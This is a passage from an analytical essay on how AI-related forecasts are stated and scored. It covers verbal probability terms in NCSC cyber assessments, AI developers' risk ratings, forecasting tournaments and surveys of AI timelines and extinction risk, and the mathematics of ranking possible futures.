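The NCSC's newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), has projections to 2028. Most events are more likely to happen by a later deadline, so a higher probability for 2028 would not show that the NCSC had changed its mind about 2027. To show that, the NCSC would have to give a new probability for the original question about 2027.

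### Nine times "almost certainly"

Busy officials may read only the key judgements at the top of an assessment. In the two NCSC assessments, nine of the 14 probability terms in the key judgements are "almost certainly". The key judgements do not include the judgement about fully automated attacks.

Some of the nine could hardly turn out false. The NCSC was almost certain, for example, that keeping pace with frontier AI would be critical to cyber resilience for the next decade, which is closer to advice than to a forecast. It was also almost certain of a "digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and systems that don't, because it saw only a remote chance of universal access to AI for defence. But one small firm without such tools would make access less than universal, so even 1% would be too high an estimate of that chance.

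Nine clear successes would still prove little. Suppose the events a forecaster calls "almost certain" happen only 85% of the time. If the events were independent, she would get nine out of nine right about 23% of the time. These nine events are far from independent, because most of them depend on AI becoming more useful to attackers.

In the body of its 2025 assessment, the NCSC wrote that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. This forecast could have been tested if the NCSC had named a set of flaws and given the median delay. Anyone could then have repeated the measurement in 2027 to see whether the delay had shrunk, though it would still be hard to say how much of any change was due to AI.

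The "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable applies only if defences lag or do not change. The NCSC also thought it highly likely that AI would improve skilled attackers' ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. If attackers improve and defences stay the same, it is hard to see how critical systems could avoid becoming more vulnerable, so a probability below 50% is puzzling. Perhaps the analysts meant a large increase in vulnerability, or were partly thinking of the chance that defences would lag, but readers can't tell which.

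The condition is sensible because the NCSC publishes these assessments partly to persuade organisations to improve their security. If they do, and the harm never occurs, the warning may still have been right. A forecast that states "if defences lag" allows for this, but someone has to decide afterwards whether defences lagged.

### What happens to the words afterwards

Most people learn of an assessment through a press release, a speech or a news story, and these often change the probability words. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "likely contribute" to the ransomware threat, but it wrote "will contribute" in its press release the same day.

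A bigger change occurred in May 2025, when an NCSC press release said that developers would "almost certainly" put quick releases before security. The assessment itself said "there is a risk" that they will, a phrase that is not on the yardstick and fits any probability above zero. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the assessment, said that AI "is going to" increase the frequency and intensity of attacks. Tech Monitor, which quoted him, weakened a different judgement from "almost certainly" to "likely".

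In November 2026, accounts of an NCSC forecast again differed in how certain they were. The NCSC judged that criminals were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* uses "likely". The headline of the NCSC's press release *Cyber chief* (2026) describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". A reader could therefore take the probability to be about 80–90%, about 55–75% or a certainty, depending on which page she read.

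The judgement is one of the NCSC's clearest because it names the tool, the attackers, the targets and a year. With a little more work, it could read: "There is an 85% chance that by 31 December 2028, the NCSC will have publicly confirmed a ransomware attack on a UK critical infrastructure operator in which the malware used an AI model while running." A press officer could still leave out the number, but a journalist would be less likely to replace it with a different one, and anyone could check in 2029 whether the forecast had come true.

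### "Very low", "low" and "cannot rule out"

AI developers also rate risks in words, but the ratings considered here come without published numerical ranges. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk "very low". In the card for Opus 5.5, in September, it rated the risk "low". (Alignment risk is the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.)

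The new word shows that Anthropic rated the risk higher in September than in July, but not how much higher. The probability of serious harm could have gone from 0.01% to 0.1%, or from 1% to 5%. It may not have changed, because "risk" usually covers both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Anthropic could also have chosen the higher rating because it had become less sure of its evidence. A separate confidence rating would have shown this.

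As with "unlikely", no single outcome could prove a rating of "low" or "very low" wrong. Over many models, outsiders could check whether serious incidents were more common among those rated "low" than among those rated "very low". This check requires only the order of the ratings. However, outsiders would need to count incidents consistently, and a developer that takes a higher rating seriously will add safeguards, which make incidents rarer among the higher-rated models.

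In August 2026, OpenAI used a different kind of phrase when it said it "cannot rule out" that its model GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, the top level for cyber capabilities in the company's safety framework. On 1 September it designated the model Critical. OpenAI's statement would have been just as true if further tests had cleared the model, so the designation doesn't show that the company forecast well. "Cannot rule out" could describe a probability of 2% or 90%. Kent reserved "possible" for roughly this use. If OpenAI had no good estimate, the phrase was more candid than "unlikely" would have been.

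The phrase was useful as a warning because readers learned from it that OpenAI did not yet have the evidence to treat Astra as below the Critical level. Anyone planning defences therefore had a reason to start before the designation.

### What a committee can sign

The best argument for words like "likely" is that a group can agree on them and act. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) jointly warned that advanced AI models were likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). The five governments would have struggled to agree on an exact probability, such as 68%. They also told organisations to treat cyber risk as a matter for their leaders, and that advice would have been the same whether the probability was 60% or 90%.

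A small calculation shows when this works. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would certainly prevent a harm of $1 billion, so it is worth buying if the probability of the harm is above 1%. Three members of a company's safety board put that probability at 3%, 20% and 60%, and may never agree on a number. But all three estimates are above 1%, so the members all want the safeguard and can all sign a statement that the company "cannot rule out" the harm, and settling their disagreement would not change the decision.

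The next decision may be harder. If a stronger safeguard against the remaining danger costs $300 million, it is worth buying only at a probability above 30%, so one member wants it and two don't. The phrase they signed doesn't help them decide, and outsiders can't tell from it that they disagree. Kent's board had the same problem with "serious possibility". The members could just as easily have signed "more than 1%", which would have justified the first safeguard and let readers know exactly what they had agreed. They could also have published their three estimates.

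A phrase that triggers action can be tested as an alarm, even if no single outcome could show it to be wrong. For OpenAI's "cannot rule out", this would mean counting how many models received the warning, how many of those turned out to be Critical, and how many models became Critical without a warning. If OpenAI used the phrase for every new model, it would never miss a Critical one, but the warning would soon be uninformative. Astra provides only one warning and one designation, both decided by OpenAI. A fair test would need many more models and an outside evaluator to decide which were Critical.

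## What can be learned from AI forecasts made in numbers?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the dangers facing humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. It ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) first made forecasts alone, then debated them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups argued and revised their forecasts again. It rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study that draws on the results.

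By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares these answers with the forecasts, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the findings. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four results in AI.

| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
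| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

### Three benchmarks and a gold medal

The first three rows presumably give the probability that models would score at least as high as they did, since 21.4% would be far too high for any exact score. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities of this kind are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. For example, results are above her median half the time and in the top fifth of her probability distribution a fifth of the time.

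All three benchmark results landed in about the top fifth of the superforecasters' range. If the benchmarks were independent, a well-calibrated group would have only a 0.8% chance of this (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the three scores always rose together, the chance would be 20%. The true chance is probably nearer 20%, because one better model raises the scores on many tests at once. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes a similar point about five newer benchmarks, whose scores are correlated, perhaps because they all measure the same underlying ability. For the experts, whose three figures are all 43.5% or lower, the same calculation gives 8% and 43.5%, which is weak evidence that they were poorly calibrated.

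The Olympiad result looks worse, especially for the superforecasters, who had given it about a 1 in 43 chance, though someone who answers 38 questions should expect roughly one surprise of that size.

The four results are therefore good evidence that both groups leaned towards forecasting slow progress, superforecasters more so, but poor evidence of how well either group is calibrated. Forecasts in words would have hidden much of this lean. On the American intelligence scale, all three of the experts' benchmark figures count as "unlikely", and so does the superforecasters' 20.1% for QuALITY, although the experts thought that result more than twice as likely.

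Participants were too optimistic about some technologies, so they weren't simply sceptical of new ones. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines actually did.

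Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage, since many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Extrapolation has also worked on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark for AI forecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in scores and found that models could match expert human forecasters in about a year. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several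 models were already statistically tied with superforecasters.

Professional forecasters had underestimated AI before. In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked them to predict the best score on MATH in June 2022. They expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The result fell in the far right tail of their forecasts. By the second year of the contest, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters were still too low, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports. Steinhardt also made his own forecasts for 2023. The result on MATH fell at his 41st percentile and the result on MMLU at his 66th, so at least one person who knew the field expected about the right speed. (Two results cannot show that he is well calibrated, of course.)

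### Five problems out of fifteen

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing survey that the institute now runs, known as LEAP, in which 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, make new forecasts every month. When a question is about a quantity, panelists usually give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, so each answer shows how unsure that person is. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts came from this uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. The median alone would not show, for example, that a quarter of the experts expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from AI-discovered drugs, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

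Late in 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks. The paper *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports that the best model scored 0% on these problems in the first tests. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% weeks after the survey closed.

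But the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If these were a random sample of hard problems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. A commenter on the institute's post noticed that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total, so ability may have risen less than the score did. The forecast still missed badly, since the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

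In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP's panelists how long METR's longest 80% time horizon for software tasks would be by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR's best result rose from 1.5 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes. The forecasts have probably turned out too low since then. If recent models finish tasks of about a working week, as Faisal's article relayed, an 80% horizon only a tenth as long would be about four hours, above all three medians.

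LEAP's forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, has proved less accurate. The median expert expected a score of 75% on the three easier of its four tiers by 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. All of these misses are in the same direction, but they're no more independent than the misses of 2022.

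A different group did much better. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
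| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters had mostly found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected that milestone after 2030 did slightly better, though the difference could be chance, so the results don't show that expecting fast progress made people more accurate. The short horizon probably helped the group forecast well, and many participants could also see the scores of o3, a model that OpenAI announced just before the year began.

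The forecasters did less well on the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. A fourth forecast, 40% for persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

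### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks some of them about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided AI will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

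An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that in the latest survey, from December 2024, researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2042, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2098. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The forecast for tasks implies at least a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2042, 56 years earlier than the forecast for occupations.

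The gap used to be even wider. The dates for "every task" and "every occupation" were 2059 and 2164 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but the definitions and the way it asks the questions may contribute. Perhaps people think of computer work when they read "every task", and of priests and nursery teachers when they read "every occupation".

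AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability, and others for the probability that it will occur by a given year. Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve through each person's points and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps need judgement. Suppose three people put the 50% point at 2030, 2045 and 2150. The median of their dates is 2045 and the average is 2075. Neither is a mistake, so a date such as 2042 depends partly on choices like this.

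The forecast date also depends on who answers. The participants in AI Digest's survey read the same definition of high-level machine intelligence at about the same time, and their median date was 12 years earlier, in 2030. Changing the question from "every task" to "every occupation" made a larger difference, 56 years. To find out why two forecasts of AI disagree, it therefore helps to compare the questions before the forecasters.

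Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, so forecasts and surveys can give very different answers without contradicting each other. LEAP's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey's definition required only the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) avoids the term and forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software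 engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, gives a median of mid-2028.

LEAP's dates also come with a condition that is easy to lose. They assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This treats the median answers as if one expert had given them all, so it is only approximate.)

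### Ten percent

In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18.3%. The same 10% figure came up often in the September 2026 debate about AI extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told interviewers the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high.

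These forecasts agree much less than they seem to. The survey question had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but are disempowered. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within ten years, so he is far more pessimistic than a researcher who gives the survey's question 10%. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article kept his number but changed the deadline from "within the next decade" to "this decade", which is about six years earlier.

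Still, readers can at least work out what Hubinger claimed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano's view that there is "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but this wording is too vague to show whether he and Hubinger disagree.

People who answer "10%" have often picked a round number rather than calculated a probability. Half the forecasts in the geopolitical tournament were multiples of ten, even though those forecasters had news reports and past cases to work from. Round answers can also exaggerate a change in opinion. Across all three versions of the survey's question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If two dozen of them had written 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. The median's rise from 5% to 10% may therefore reflect a modest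 change in opinion, even though the figure doubled.

The sample is another reason for caution. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, but only about 10% responded. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. Their views could differ a lot from other researchers'. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, but his interview is part of a series by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which says its sample is unrepresentative.

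Superforecasters tend to give much lower probabilities than experts. In the 2022 tournament, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for experts, according to the institute's main report, introduced in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The gap was wider in a pilot survey that METR ran with the institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters gave probabilities for four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption in a single year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Participants' answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or thousands, and there were so few participants that losing one could change a median a great deal.

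Outcomes won't settle these disagreements in time to be useful. Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction in the next ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and a reader trusts both equally. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it survives, the reader's trust should shift only from 50–50 to about 47–53 in the second forecaster's favor, because the first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%.

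Forecasters' accuracy on nearer-term questions might show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views on long-term risks. Because those questions also cover subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, this finding doesn't rule out that the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk come from the same bias that made them miss the Olympiad result. But the four AI results are too few to show that they do.

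### Why people still ask for a number

People who want a number can accept nearly all of these objections. Their best reply is that governments and companies have to act before anyone knows the answer, and already make some assumption about how likely a danger is when they decide how much to spend on it. If an adviser writes down 10%, others can ask what she included, compare the number with her other beliefs and notice if it changes.

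In METR's pilot survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become at least three times faster before 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI systems were outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. So most of the disagreement about faster progress seems to have been about whether AI would reach that level, which a test can check. The two groups still disagreed about extreme events when asked to suppose that progress had become three times faster, or even ten times. The superforecasters doubted that physical limits and human intervention would let AI transform the world so quickly. Different evidence would be needed to settle that disagreement, and METR could distinguish it from the first only because it had asked for conditional probabilities.

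When forecasts are given as numbers, readers can also work out in advance how strongly each possible outcome would favour one group's forecast over another's. The next tournament questions will be resolved in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

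## How much does a ranking of futures tell?

A forecaster who doesn't trust herself to give a probability such as 30% may still be sure that one future is more likely than another. Her ranking doesn't show how much more likely, but it limits the probabilities she can consistently assign, and those limits are easy to calculate.

### What an order implies

Suppose she ranks four ranges for how much METR's longest 50% time horizon will grow during 2027. She thinks fast growth (at least 4 but less than 16 times) is the most likely, followed by moderate growth (at least 2 but less than 4 times), slow growth (less than 2 times) and explosive growth (16 times or more). Exactly one of these must occur, so her probabilities have to add up to 100%.

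Fast growth must therefore have a probability of at least 25%. If it had less, so would the other three, and the total would fall short of 100%. Slow growth can't have more than a third, because two other ranges are at least as likely. For any list of n exclusive and exhaustive outcomes,

p₁ ≥ 1/n and pₖ ≤ 1/k

where p₁ is the probability of the top outcome and pₖ that of the outcome in k-th place. Every outcome below the top could have a probability of zero.

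| Growth in 2027, from most to least likely | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Centroid weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 25% | 100% | 52% |
| moderate | 0% | 50% | 27% |
| slow | 0% | 33% | 15% |
| explosive | 0% | 25% | 6% |

Within these limits, fast growth could be nearly certain, or it could have a probability of 26%, which British analysts would call "unlikely". Yet a reader who hears that it is "the most likely outcome" may well think it is likely. On a list of ten futures, the top one could have a probability of just over 10%. If the list left out a possible future, that probability could be even lower.

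The order also depends on where the forecaster draws the borders between futures. If she split fast growth into two ranges, moderate growth might move into first place even if her beliefs stayed the same.

The last column of the table shows rank-order centroid weights, which people often use when they need numbers and have only a ranking. They come from four extreme cases that fit the order. Fast growth could be certain, it could share the probability equally with moderate growth, the top three ranges could have a third each, or all four could have a quarter. The average of fast growth's probabilities in these cases is (100% + 50% + 33.3% + 25%) / 4, or about 52%. *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024) gives the general formula, which for the outcome in k-th place is

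wₖ = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

Anyone who uses these weights assumes that every set of probabilities in the right order is equally plausible. But if the forecaster had 28%, 26%, 24% and 22% in mind, the weights would nearly double her probability for fast growth and cut her probability for explosive growth by more than two thirds.

Researchers have tested the weights mainly on a different problem, in which people rank the features of a choice, such as cost and safety, by how much they matter. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found centroid weights more accurate than two other formulas at picking out the best option. Centroid weights did relatively poorly in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, which compared eight formulas with weights that people had given in real decisions. One of the better formulas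 made each weight 0.716 times the one above it. For four outcomes this gives about 39%, 28%, 20% and 14%, which are much closer together than the centroid weights. People may not spread probabilities the way they spread importance, so neither set of numbers is a very reliable estimate of what a forecaster believes.

### When the order settles a decision

Sometimes a ranking is enough to choose between two policies, whatever the exact probabilities are. Suppose a ministry can hire AI inspectors now or wait a year. If growth is fast, hiring now is $4 million better than waiting. If growth is moderate or slow, the inspectors have too little to do, and if it is explosive, their training is soon out of date. In all three of these cases, hiring now is $1 million worse than waiting.

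To check whether the ranking is enough to make the choice, the ministry lists these advantages from the most likely future to the least likely and takes running averages. The first average is 4, the second is the average of 4 and −1, and so on. The lower half of the table repeats the test for a ministry that would lose $3 million if growth were explosive, because it would have to retrain everyone.

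| | Fast | Moderate | Slow | Explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of hiring now ($ million) | +4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Running average | 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Advantage with retraining ($ million) | +4 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Running average | 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | −0.25 |

Without retraining, all four averages are positive, so hiring now has the better expected result under every set of probabilities that fits the ranking. The test works because each running average is the expected advantage in one of the four extreme cases behind the centroid weights. If M₁ to M₄ are the running averages, the expected advantage is

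(p₁ − p₂)M₁ + 2(p₂ − p₃)M₂ + 3(p₃ − p₄)M₃ + 4p₄M₄

Given the ranking, none of the multipliers is negative, and they add up to 1. The expected advantage is therefore a weighted average of M₁ to M₄, so it can't be negative if all four are positive. With probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, for example, the multipliers are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the expected advantage is $1.5 million.

With retraining, the last average is negative, so the ranking doesn't settle the choice. If the four futures are equally likely, waiting is better by $250,000. With centroid weights, the ministry would conclude that hiring now is better by about $1.5 million and might not notice that the answer depended on the weights.

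The forecaster can often close a gap like this without giving exact probabilities. Suppose she adds that fast growth is at least twice as likely as moderate growth. The probability of fast growth must then be at least 40%, and that of explosive growth at most 20%. In the worst case for hiring now, the probabilities are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and hiring now is still better by $600,000. *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities* covers the general problem of how far inequalities and bounds like these can rank strategies.

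If she has nothing to add, the ministry could choose the policy with the highest guaranteed expected value. Suppose hiring now is worth $5 million, $1 million, $1 million and −$2 million in the four futures, and waiting is worth $1 million, $2 million, $2 million and $1 million. The lowest running average is $1.25 million for hiring and $1 million for waiting, so the ministry would hire now. This rule is cautious but slightly odd, because the ministry would be judging the two policies under different probabilities. Hiring does worst when all four futures are equally likely, and waiting does worst when fast growth is certain.

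Rankings are least useful for rare disasters. In the earlier example, a $500 million defence against a $50 billion cyberattack is worth buying if the attack's probability is above 1%. If a forecaster ranks the attack last among four futures, its probability could be anything from 0% to 25%. The running averages, in billions of dollars, are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +12. The first average stays negative if she moves the attack up to third or second place, so she can't tell from her ranking whether to buy the defence unless she ranks the attack first.

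### Three experts who go round in a circle

A government will usually ask several experts, and their rankings may not combine into a single ranking. Suppose Cora, Dan and Eve each rank three futures for AI progress over the next five years: it stalls, continues at its present pace or accelerates.

| | Stalls | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Dan | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
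| Eve | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Cora and Eve think a stall is more likely than progress at the present pace. Cora and Dan think the present pace is more likely than acceleration. But Dan and Eve think acceleration is more likely than a stall, so the majority views don't form a consistent ranking, even though each expert's views do. Averaging the ranks doesn't help, since every future has an average rank of 2.

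A chair who didn't notice this could decide the result by accident through the order of the comparisons. If she first asks the experts to compare a stall with the present pace, and then to compare the winner with acceleration, acceleration wins. If she starts with the present pace and acceleration, and then compares the winner with a stall, the stall wins.

Eve thinks that AI will either automate its own research or run out of investors, so she ranks the present pace as the least likely of the three futures. Her view is unusual but not silly. If no expert had ranked this middle future last, the majority's rankings could not have formed a circle.

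The experts could escape the problem by giving probabilities and averaging them:

| | Stalls | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Dan | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Eve | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| **Average** | **32%** | **35%** | **33%** |

The present pace now comes first, though only just. If Eve had instead given 15%, 5% and 80%, her ranking would be the same, but acceleration would lead with 47%. The rankings alone couldn't show whether she slightly favoured acceleration or was nearly sure of it. (A simple average isn't the only way to combine probabilities, and other methods could give a different winner when the race is this close.)

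### Scoring an order

A forecaster's rankings are fairly easy to score when she ranks many lists of futures. Suppose she ranks four outcomes in each of 100 cases, and the outcome that occurs is the one she ranked first in 45 cases, second in 28, third in 17 and fourth in 10. The average rank of the outcomes that occurred is 1.92, while random ranking would average about 2.5. The counts also fall from each rank to the next, as they should.

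Detecting a small error takes many cases. If first choices really occur 40% of the time and second choices 30%, she would need about 280 rankings before the difference was twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). She would also need to compare the results with those of a simple rule, because someone who always puts "things go on as before" first may score well without knowing anything about the subject.

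A single outcome shows very little about which forecaster did better. Suppose METR's horizon does grow fast in 2027, and that one forecaster had ranked fast growth first of four ranges while another had ranked it third. The first might have given her ranges, in order, 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, while the second gave his 34%, 33%, 32% and 1%. He would then have given fast growth a probability of 32%, compared with her 26%. A scorer could assign centroid weights to both rankings and calculate Brier scores, but would then be grading numbers that neither forecaster had chosen. Rankings of AI's long-term future have this problem because only one of those futures will happen.

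### Forty-seven conditions in 2022

Many published rankings of AI futures come from ratings. For *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) surveyed people about 47 conditions that might shape advanced AI, such as a sudden jump in capability or an international arms race. They sorted the conditions into 14 groups and collected 79 completed surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much it would affect society and security. They recruited through AI companies, universities, risk analysts and online forums, so respondents ranged from specialists to people with only basic knowledge.

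A version of the survey form, *AI Alternative Futures*, offers five labels for likelihood, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", beside a scale from 0–10% to 91–100%. According to the form, the aim is to create a continuum, "not prediction". Kilian and colleagues converted the answers to scores and averaged them. The highest likelihood score was 78, for the United States, Europe or their close allies developing advanced AI first. The highest impact score was 88, for a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days.

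The likelihood scores can't be probabilities, although Kilian and colleagues sometimes call them percentages. High-level AI scored 42 for arriving in under 20 years, 66 for 20 to 40 years and 43 for over 40 years. These scores add up to 151, even though the three periods should exclude one another. (Their definitions overlap slightly, since one ends in 2040 and the next starts in 2035, but that can't explain the extra 51 points.) The scores for the four speeds of takeoff add up to 188.

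The average score in both groups is close to 50, although one group has three conditions and the other has four. If respondents had divided 100% among the conditions, the averages would have been 33 and 25. They seem instead to have rated each condition by itself and stayed near the middle of the scale. Kilian and colleagues had told them to judge each condition independently, partly because some conditions could occur together.

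The scores may still be usable as a ranking. Respondents clearly thought 20 to 40 years more likely than either alternative. But the one-point gap between under 20 years and over 40 years is too small to rank those two. If individual answers typically varied by 25 points, chance alone would produce gaps of about four points between two averages from 79 people. Two versions of a moderate takeoff tied at 55, so the scores don't rank them even taken at face value.

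Kilian and colleagues then combined conditions into scenarios by averaging their scores. Human-level AI scored 51 and a competitive takeoff 55, so the pair got 53. If these scores were probabilities, the pair could be no more likely than human-level AI alone, at 51%, and if the two conditions were independent, the pair's probability would be 28%. The ranking of the scenarios is therefore much less trustworthy than the ranking of the conditions in them.

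The lowest score for capability, 27, went to AI systems staying about as capable as they were in 2022, which did not happen. This early result fits the ranking, but it is little evidence that the rest of the order is good, because any sensible ranking would have put that condition low.

### Twenty-four risks in 2025

A newer ranking is based on proper probabilities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

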